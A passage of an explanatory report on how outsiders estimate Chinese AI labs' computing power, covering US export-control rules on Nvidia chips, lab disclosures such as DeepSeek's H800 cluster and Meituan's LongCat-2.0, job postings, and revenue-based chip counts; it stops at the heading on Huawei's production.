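# How accurately outsiders can estimate Chinese AI labs' computing power, and how export controls limit disclosure

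## Chips, computing capacity and the US rules on China's access

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI build large AI models. Several of them publish the finished models for anyone to download, but they disclose far less about the hardware used to build and run them. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks, and serving it to the public can take thousands more. A lab's computing capacity, or compute, therefore limits how big a model it can build, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve. Outsiders cannot say exactly how much compute a given Chinese lab has, and even careful estimates have wide margins of error.

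AI companies everywhere are secretive about hardware, but US export controls set the Chinese case apart. These rules require a licence to send certain chips, or supply certain services, to listed countries, firms or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Most of the best AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, and since October 2022 they have reached Chinese labs by routes that leave very different evidence. Nvidia reports its lawful sales to investors, while smugglers report nothing and a data-centre company in Malaysia that rents chips to a Chinese customer has little reason to publicise this.

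*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated the national total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (the Nvidia chip that most analysts use as a yardstick), with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its author was confident in the order of magnitude but not much more. The four big American cloud providers would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms. Estimating a single lab's compute is harder still, because the analyst also has to work out which chips belong to whom.

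### In China, Chinese-owned, or usable

"China's compute" can mean the chips located in China, the chips Chinese companies own, or the chips Chinese labs can use. These totals can differ widely. Suppose a Singaporean company owns Nvidia servers in Malaysia and runs jobs on them for a lab in Beijing. Counts of chips in China and of Chinese-owned chips would both miss those servers, even though the lab may be training its next model on them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes a similar real case, in which Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

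A server that ByteDance owns in China adds nothing to DeepSeek's capacity unless ByteDance rents it to DeepSeek. If it does, a careless analyst will count the server twice, once for each company.

What matters most for a lab is compute access, meaning all the capacity it can use, whether it owns the chips, borrows them from a parent company or rents them at home or abroad. Access is also the hardest of these quantities to observe, because a rental contract can begin or end without any chips moving. ChinaTalk's national figure measures access. It is the sum of the stock inside China (lawful imports, smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips) and the chips abroad that Chinese users reach over a network, which is called remote access.

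### What an H100-equivalent measures

Chips differ so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which ChinaTalk takes from the research organisation Epoch AI. A chip's value in H100e is its rated number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. (An 8-bit operation is arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a common format in AI work.) The H100 is rated at about 1,979 trillion such operations per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, is rated at 296 trillion, so it counts as 0.15 H100e.

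Some analysts now measure computing capacity in equivalents of the newer Nvidia B300, or B300e. The conversion depends heavily on the numerical precision used to compare chips. The B300 does about three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, while the H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. An H100 therefore counts as roughly 0.4 B300e if the analyst uses 8-bit ratings for both chips, but about 0.13 if the analyst compares the H100's 8-bit rating with the B300's 4-bit one. A total in B300e without a stated precision could be wrong by a factor of three, even if the evidence behind it is sound.

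Most of the chips that matter belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, its successor Blackwell, or Huawei's Ascend line, which includes the newer 950 series. The table gives 8-bit ratings, most of them calculated by dividing ChinaTalk's H100e totals by its chip counts.

| Chip | Family | H100e per chip | Nvidia's sales to buyers in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia, before Hopper | 0.32 | No licence needed until October 2022 |
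| A800 | Nvidia, before Hopper | 0.32 | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H800 | Hopper | 1.0 | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H100 | Hopper | 1.0 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H20 | Hopper | 0.15 | Lawful without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1.0 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | about 2.5 | Licence needed throughout |
| 910B | Ascend | 0.34 | Made by Huawei |
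| 910C | Ascend | 0.77 | Made by Huawei |

All of these are theoretical ratings. In training, even a good chip achieves only part of its rated speed on useful model calculations, a share known as utilisation. According to ChinaTalk, how close Huawei's chips and software come to their specifications is an open question.

Estimates of how much computing capacity H20 chips provide can depend heavily on the measure used. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese buyers purchased 1,495,352 H20s, equal to 223,658 H100e. Nvidia reduced the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast. An H20 can read 4.0 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the standard server version of the H100. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same H20s match about 1.79 million H100s, eight times the H100e figure.

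The better guide of the two depends on the task. In training, a chip processes thousands of words at once. It fetches each of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from memory and applies it to every word in the batch, so each fetch is used for thousands of multiplications. Training speed is therefore limited by arithmetic speed and by the links between chips, which have to keep exchanging results. It takes nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100.

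Answering a user is different, because a model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chip must read through the weights again for each token. With a single user, the chip does only one multiplication and one addition for each weight it reads, so nearly all of the H100's extra arithmetic capacity goes unused. For a model of 50 billion weights at one byte each, the H100 needs about 15 milliseconds to read them all and the H20 needs 12.5, which limits the H100 to about 67 tokens per second and the H20 to 80.

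Operators can use more of a chip's arithmetic capacity by serving many users in the same pass. The H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and the H20 about 74. At two operations per weight per user, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at around 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at around 295. These figures ignore the memory traffic that each conversation creates, and including it would favor the H20. Reading a long prompt, however, is more like training than like writing a reply. ChinaTalk's remark that the H20 is "arguably more powerful" than the H100 for serving users therefore holds only for some workloads. H100e is still a fair first measure of what a stock of chips can train, but it badly understates how many people a lab can serve with H20s.

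### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Part of the rule took effect that day, and it was formally published on 13 October, according to JD Supra. BIS later said the rule aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced computing chips. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing its chips' data exchange while leaving their arithmetic speed nearly unchanged. Chinese customers could lawfully buy the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, for about a year. An H800 counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e).

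In October 2023, BIS issued a second round of controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the restrictions to the A800 and H800. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the rule kept the earlier performance threshold and added one for "performance density", or performance relative to chip size, so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining more small chips.

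The regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The H20, Nvidia's next design for China, has a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the 2023 thresholds, which begins at 2,400. Nvidia sold the H20 until April 2025, when the US government told the company that it also needed an export licence for that chip.

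A lesser-known part of the 2023 controls depends on where the customer is headquartered. Since 17 November 2023, sending an advanced chip to a company headquartered in China has required a licence, even when the chip goes to a subsidiary in another country, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). (D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) Many in the industry lost track of this requirement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force, but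 added that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using chips they already had.

Meanwhile, Washington had loosened one control. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved chips of the H200 class to case-by-case review for buyers in China, while Chinese-headquartered firms elsewhere still faced a presumption of denial. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Its memory bandwidth is below the rule's ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second, while the B200's is above it. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and requires the recipient to screen its users so that no barred party gains remote access. The policy change doesn't show that any chips were delivered, and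 ChinaTalk left the H200 out of its count because it could not confirm the orders, which seemed to be in regulatory limbo.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

None of this restricted ordinary renting of computing capacity. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese lab could therefore lawfully rent time in Johor on a B200, a chip it could not lawfully import.

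BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it takes effect immediately while the agency takes comments. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). It creates two separate licence requirements.

Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a foreign data centre that supplies significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. This requirement applies wherever the data centre is located. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

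The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That works out to about 760 H100s or 300 B200s, a small cluster for a company that trains large models. Facilities that share work over a network as one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster across two buildings. Separate small rentals from unconnected operators do appear to stay below the threshold, and they would be even harder for outsiders to detect than one large rental.

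The other requirement is that advanced chips now need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. Under this exemption, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a destination licence, but on the wording of the rule the use requirement still applies if the company intends to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese firm.

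The use requirement also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance, which run both recommenders and language models. The same chips can run either, and shipping records don't show which one they are running.

A data centre that was already supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes a separate 30-day allowance, with conditions, for shipments already on their way. The 30 days end on a Saturday, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm of that name, gives Monday 21 December as the last day. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

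The rule also affects China's supply by formally repealing the Diffusion Rule and by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. Suppliers reacted well before any deadline. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia had told the firms that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

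### Who was allowed to do what, and who is liable

The party that ships or transfers a chip is responsible for getting any licence required. For direct sales, that is normally Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. A Chinese company that bought H800s in the summer of 2023 or H20s in 2024 broke no US rule by buying them, and it breaks none by running them today. The same can't be assumed of an H100 or a B200 in China, because those chips have needed a licence for practically their whole commercial life. A chip's model and purchase date therefore largely determine its legal status, which is one reason a lab might hesitate to disclose either.

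Smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China without the required licence. It was never lawful, though the first sale of the chips often is. A distributor may lawfully buy servers for a data centre in Malaysia (before November 2026, without any licence), and the offence occurs when somebody sends them on to China. The US government calls this a reexport and claims authority over it wherever it happens, so the intermediary is liable even if it has no presence in the United States. The original exporter is also liable if it knew the servers would be sent on. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid liability by declining to look. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

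The Chinese buyer can also be liable. General Prohibition Ten of the regulations forbids buying, storing or using a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Prosecutors can rarely take action against a company in Hangzhou or Beijing, so the more practical threat is the Entity List, the BIS register of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US goods without a licence.

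Whether rented chips needed a licence used to depend on who owned the hardware. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to a lab in Beijing, and under the 2009 and 2014 advice neither the company nor the lab needed a licence. But from November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to sell the same chips to the lab's own Malaysian subsidiary.

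A cluster that a foreign company builds for a single Chinese tenant falls between these cases, and its status is disputed. BIS describes the older requirement as covering chips "for entities headquartered in" China, and "for" can be read two ways. If it includes tenants, some large overseas projects may have been unlawful from the start, but if it includes only owners and recipients, they were lawful until this November. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable", and the 2009 and 2014 advice gives operators a good argument against them.

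Since 19 November, cloud providers themselves can need a licence. This applies when a data centre bought its chips for another purpose and later starts supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold. Its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must then get the licence, even if that party had no role in the original export. The stated consequence is milder for a data centre that was already providing such services and misses the February deadline. It will "face future export restrictions", which is still serious for a business that has to keep buying new chips. A Chinese lab renting the capacity does not have to apply for anything, but it could lose the service, and BIS warns that it may add foreign persons involved in evasion to the Entity List.

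These rules do not appear to cover chips inside the United States. The new requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and shipping a server from a factory in Texas to a data centre in Virginia is none of these. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues noted that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

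## What Chinese labs disclose about their hardware

Most of what Chinese labs have disclosed about their chips is in technical reports, the long papers they publish alongside new models. These reports detail the model's design, training and test results, and some include a short passage on hardware. That passage normally covers a single training run. It leaves out the lab's other chips and usually omits who owns the hardware, where it is and when the lab acquired it.

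### DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one of the most detailed accounts of a Chinese lab's hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Each server holds eight chips connected by NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, and an InfiniBand network connects the servers.

DeepSeek also reports how long the chips ran, in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one chip, or graphics processing unit, running for one hour. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million would occupy all 2,048 chips for about 57 days. Assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million.

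That is an estimate of what the final run would have cost at a typical rental price. DeepSeek spent more than that on V3, because the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the company states. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) suggests that a final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. If that was true of V3, the whole project used at least 14 million GPU-hours, enough to keep 2,048 chips busy for more than nine months. DeepSeek may have used this one cluster for most of a year, or it may have had many more chips.

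There is good reason to believe the chips really were H800s. The H800 exchanges data more slowly than the H100, and DeepSeek's engineers describe elaborate workarounds for slow connections. For example, they sent each token to at most four servers and set aside 20 of each chip's processing units just to move data. They give the NVLink speed as 160 gigabytes per second, far below Nvidia's rating of 450 in each direction for the H100.

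The number of chips is harder to check. The engineers split the model into 16 stages and spread part of each stage across 64 chips, so the total had to be a multiple of 1,024. A cluster of 2,048 chips fits, but the same layout would also work on 1,024 or 4,096.

DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3's base model to reason, in January 2025, but did not disclose the training cost until September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in Nature, gave the cost in its supplementary material. An appendix to the company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has the details. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, and the same 512 for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing some of the training data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000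 GPU-hours, or roughly $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This does not include the base model, which cost about $6 million more, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s, an older Nvidia chip, for early experiments with a smaller model. It lists only H800s in its description of the V3 cluster, and it does not give the number of A100s in the passage on R1. A lab can therefore describe a training run accurately and still leave out a large part of its hardware.

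US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek also had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls took effect, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The R1 paper doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it covers only the chips that DeepSeek used for R1.

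Information about the chips that serve DeepSeek's users can be incomplete in a similar way. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a competing Huawei system, describes how DeepSeek runs V3 and R1 on H800s. A group of 32 chips processes users' prompts, and a group of 144 generates the replies. To calculate the total number of chips, an analyst would need to know how many groups of each kind DeepSeek operates.

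### Newer models and missing chip counts

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, gave less detail than DeepSeek had. *Kimi K2* (July 2025) names the H800 as the training chip and describes servers with eight H800s and two terabytes of system memory each, but does not give the number of servers. Moonshot trained the model, which has just over a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

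DeepSeek has disclosed less about its hardware since V3. The V3 report has a section called "Compute Clusters", and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has no equivalent. DeepSeek reports that the larger V4 model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token (a mixture-of-experts design) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, which is enough to estimate how much arithmetic the training run required. It also explains how its engineers dealt with instability during training. But the chapters on infrastructure, pre-training and post-training do not name the training chip or give a chip count, GPU-hours or a cost.

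Those chapters do mention Nvidia and Huawei chips, in a passage about a method for overlapping calculation with communication. DeepSeek tested the method on both and found that it sped up ordinary serving by 1.5 to 1.73 times. The company therefore had access to both kinds of chip, though the test could have used only a few servers. DeepSeek published a version of the code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which suggests that its engineers still do much of their work on Nvidia hardware.

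Public statements about Huawei's role in V4 are also ambiguous. When DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training was done on them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that "training" can refer to several stages, and that Huawei did not specify which one used its chips. Pre-training V4 on Ascend chips would be a major achievement for Huawei, and much more demanding than using them for some of the later fine-tuning.

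Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) does not name the training chip or give the number used. It mentions the Nvidia H200 and a chip from an unnamed "alternative vendor" only as hardware on which K3 and rival models tried to write faster code. Moonshot may have needed very few H200s for this, and it could have rented them. The company also recommends that customers run K3 on systems of at least 64 chips, but its own set-up may differ.

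K3's training compute is also hard to estimate from other facts. The model uses 104 billion weights per token, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. An analyst who also knew the amount of training text could estimate the compute, but NVIDIA's page for the model lists that amount as undisclosed.

Developers of smaller models can be much more open, at least when they use Chinese chips. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small language model on 128 Ascend 910Bs for about 28 days, or around 86,000 chip-hours. That is about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's total, on a slower chip. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) covers an image generator whose developers used 224 K100 AI accelerators, a Chinese chip from Hygon, in 56 servers. They say they wanted to depend less on foreign hardware.

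Researchers at Ant International, a payments company that grew out of China's Ant Group, disclose using a more sensitive chip. *How to Train a Real-World Silicon Concierge?* (2026) reports that they serve their models on H200s. The passage on deployment gives neither the number of chips nor their location. Without the location, a reader cannot tell whether the chips are part of the stock inside China or of Chinese companies' capacity abroad.

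### LongCat-2.0 and its unnamed chip

In an unusual disclosure, Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. That is about 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Meituan did not name the manufacturer.

Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck in training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham therefore ruled out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, which has between 112 and 144. They concluded that Meituan had used the older Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something comparable.

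The K100 AI that trained JuZhou also has 64 gigabytes of memory, so memory size alone does not identify Meituan's chips as Huawei's. The choice of chip considerably changes the estimate of Meituan's compute. At 0.34 H100e each, 50,000 Huawei 910Bs would equal about 17,000 H100s. The K100 AI has about a fifth of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the ratio is similar at 8 bits, 50,000 of them would equal only about 10,000 H100s.

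The case against the 910C is also weaker than it looks. Huawei builds each 910C from two pieces of silicon with 64 gigabytes of memory apiece, and its software can treat them as separate devices. An engineer who counted each piece as an accelerator would have reported less memory than an H800 has. Meituan's cluster design is consistent with the 910C. The company said it grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs in 48 servers of eight.

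If Meituan counted each 910C as two accelerators, its 50,000 accelerators were about 25,000 910Cs, equivalent to roughly 19,000 H100s. The total for 50,000 910Bs is close to that, so an analyst who mistook one Huawei chip for the other could still estimate the computing power roughly correctly.

Meituan also said that the run finished without having to return to an earlier saved version. It did not disclose how long training took, what utilisation it achieved or how often chips failed, so outsiders cannot tell how efficiently the cluster worked. It is also unclear whether Meituan owns the chips or could use all of them again for its next model.

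The table summarises these disclosures. They are a selection, so they do not show how common each level of disclosure is across the industry.

| Model | Date | Chip named | Number given | Cluster described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | Eight chips per server, InfiniBand between servers |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800 | None | Eight chips and 2 TB of memory per server |
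| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025; cost disclosed in September | H800, with A100s for early experiments | 512 H800s; none for A100s | 64 servers of eight |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 (preview) | None for training; Nvidia and Ascend for one test | None | None |
| LongCat-2.0, from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham | June 2026 | Chinese-made, unnamed | More than 50,000 | Superpods of up to 48 machines |
| JuZhou 1.0 | June 2026 | Hygon K100 AI | 224 | 56 servers of four |
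| Kimi K3 (launch post) | July 2026 | None for training; H200 for one test | None | None |
| Index SLM | July 2026 | Ascend 910B | 128 | None |
| Ant International's models | August 2026 | H200, for serving | None | None |

### Converting computing bills into chips

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish accounts, which can reveal spending that a technical report leaves out. Two Chinese model developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, are listed in Hong Kong. If a company reports what it spent on rented computing capacity, an analyst can calculate the average number of chips it rented by dividing that sum by the price of one chip-hour and then by the number of hours in the period.

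Suppose a lab spent $100 million in a year. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per hour, that pays for 50 million chip-hours, or about 5,700 H800s running all year. At $3 it pays for 3,800, and at $1.50 for 7,600. An analyst also has to guess the type of chip, because the same bill could cover fewer fast chips or more slow ones. An annual average can also hide a short training run on a much bigger cluster.

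Purchased chips appear in the accounts as an asset that loses value over several years, so a company that builds its own data centre can add a lot of capacity while its rental bill stays flat. Chips borrowed from a parent company might not appear as spending at all.

Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own hardware, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026). Zhipu does not pay for those chips and cannot freely use them for training, so an estimate of its compute based on its revenue would probably be too high. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China, but this doesn't show where its chips are, since it could serve foreign customers from servers in China.

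### What job postings reveal

Labs also disclose something about their hardware in job postings. In June 2026, Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI collected 1,604 postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Companies have a reason to make their postings accurate, because vague or misleading ones attract the wrong applicants.

The postings show that Nvidia hardware is still important to Chinese labs. ByteDance advertised for an engineer to speed up its main system for serving language models using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, which are both software for Nvidia chips. Wu and colleagues call this a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's use of Nvidia hardware. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to applicants who knew Chinese chips, either Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon's. Z.ai told applicants that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Chinese chips. That model has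 16 billion weights, probably between a tenth and a hundredth as many as the company's largest models.

From this, the researchers guess that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often to serve models but rarely to pre-train large ones. LongCat-2.0 appears to be an exception.

The study also found evidence that younger companies are moving beyond renting. Moonshot advertised jobs in buying cloud capacity and in procuring data centres, and another posting involved combining the two. MiniMax wanted people to help build its own data centres, and DeepSeek was hiring for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. Estimates of compute access based only on cloud contracts would leave out the new sites, but a job advertisement doesn't show how big a site is or whether it has opened.

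The postings did not show how many chips a company had. A company with 500 Nvidia chips could post the same advertisement for a CUDA engineer as one with 50,000. The researchers also looked for signs that labs were renting capacity abroad and found none. This is weak evidence that labs weren't doing so, because an advertisement for a CUDA engineer in Beijing would look the same whether the servers were in China or Malaysia.

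### The leaked session with DeepSeek's founder

The most specific recent figure for DeepSeek comes from a transcript that leaked online. In July 2026, during the company's first fundraising from institutional investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered their questions in a private session. He reportedly said DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips.

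The evidence that the transcript is genuine is indirect. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused a planned follow-on round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions with investors had become public. This strongly suggests that the session took place and was leaked, but somebody could still have misheard, mistranslated or altered the number 16,000 before the text spread. The figure deserves more weight than an anonymous rumour, but less than a number in a technical report that DeepSeek published under its own name.

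Even if the transcript is accurate, "allocated" could mean either that the chips were already running in DeepSeek's data centres or that Huawei had promised to deliver them. Liang mentioned the Ascend 950 series in the session, and one version, the 950DT, was not due until late 2026. If the 16,000 included 950DTs, DeepSeek could not have been using all of them in July.

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip also depends on what the chips are used for. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that three 950DTs serve users about as fast as one Nvidia GB300, but that matching it in training a large model would take eight to ten. They consider four to one a reasonable planning figure for serving. For training, the same 16,000 chips would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

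The 16,000 figure also excludes DeepSeek's Nvidia chips, which Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the company still reserves for its most important training runs.

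## Counting legal sales and Chinese production

Chipmakers disclose far more about the hardware in China than the labs do. Nvidia and AMD report revenue to shareholders every quarter, and several Chinese chip companies publish their own reports. Analysts can use these reports to estimate how many chips Chinese customers have bought. The estimate is a national total with no breakdown by lab, but all the labs together can't have more chips than this, excluding smuggled chips and capacity abroad.

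### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells in China. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates it for Epoch AI from Nvidia's revenue from AI computing products. It works out each chip model's share of that revenue from the company's remarks to investors, then divides by the prices that journalists and analysts report.

For example, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from these products between February 2024 and January 2025, and You et al. attribute about 13% of that, or $13.3 billion, to the H20. At the average price they use, $12,200, that comes to 1.09 million chips. H20 sales in the following quarter were $4.6 billion, or another 400,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure, which also comes from Epoch AI.

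Price is the main source of uncertainty in this calculation. You et al. use a range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip for the first period and $10,000 to $13,000 for the second. The same revenue would buy 1.24 million H20s at the highest prices and 1.79 million at the lowest, so price alone can move the result by roughly 40,000 H100e in either direction. Some of the revenue also comes from complete servers. An eight-chip H100 server sells for about 38% more than the chips inside it, according to one cost breakdown, so an analyst who ignores server sales will count too many chips.

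Computing power also depends on which chips the money bought. At the midpoints of the researchers' price ranges, $1 billion buys about 34,000 H100e of computing power in H800s, 26,000 in A800s or 12,000 in H20s. Nvidia's comments to investors help to separate sales of these chips, but the company doesn't consistently report sales by model.

Export controls have made it easier to estimate how many Nvidia chips were sold legally to China. Nearly all sales of the A800, H800 and H20, Nvidia's models for China, were to Chinese customers. The A100 was sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

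One check on the method comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model by You and colleagues gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. The Hopper result is somewhat weaker evidence for the method because the researchers raised their price assumptions slightly after correcting a coding error and finding that their total exceeded Huang's. Huang's figures also exclude China, so they don't directly test the estimates for China.

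### ChinaTalk's count, line by line

ChinaTalk published its count in April 2026. The table shows the lawful imports and the Chinese-made chips, with the smallest suppliers grouped together.

| Chips | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
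| **Lawful imports** | | **about 460,000 (90% range 395,000 to 570,000)** |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Five smaller companies | 195,000 | 37,000 |
| **Chinese-made chips** | | **about 904,000 (90% range 560,000 to 1,100,000)** |

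Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in their estimate to the A100, though uncertainty about the H20's price must also contribute a good deal. The range also allows for AMD MI308X chips that Alibaba had ordered but not received.

The range for Chinese chips is much wider, and it extends further below the central estimate than above it. ChinaTalk attributes this mainly to uncertainty in converting the chips into H100e, especially Huawei's. The chip counts are less uncertain, although some smaller companies' figures stop at June 2025 and so miss later sales. The estimate also leaves out Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips, because they publish no usable specifications. If their chips resemble those of the other small suppliers, the omission makes almost no difference.

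The number of chips sold would be a very misleading measure of the Chinese industry's computing power. Huawei's Chinese rivals have together sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but their chips are so much slower that they supply less than a quarter of domestic computing power. The accuracy of the total therefore depends heavily on the Huawei estimate.

The import figure could also go out of date quickly because it excludes the H200. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, most of them H200s. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some in but had not approved large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each.

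Those 600,000 chips would equal 600,000 H100e, more than all the lawful imports in ChinaTalk's count. Whether to include them depends on whether the total is meant to measure chips sold or computing power that labs can use. If Nvidia has delivered them to a buyer, they may already appear in its revenue, but labs can't train models on chips that are still in a warehouse.

### How many chips Huawei makes

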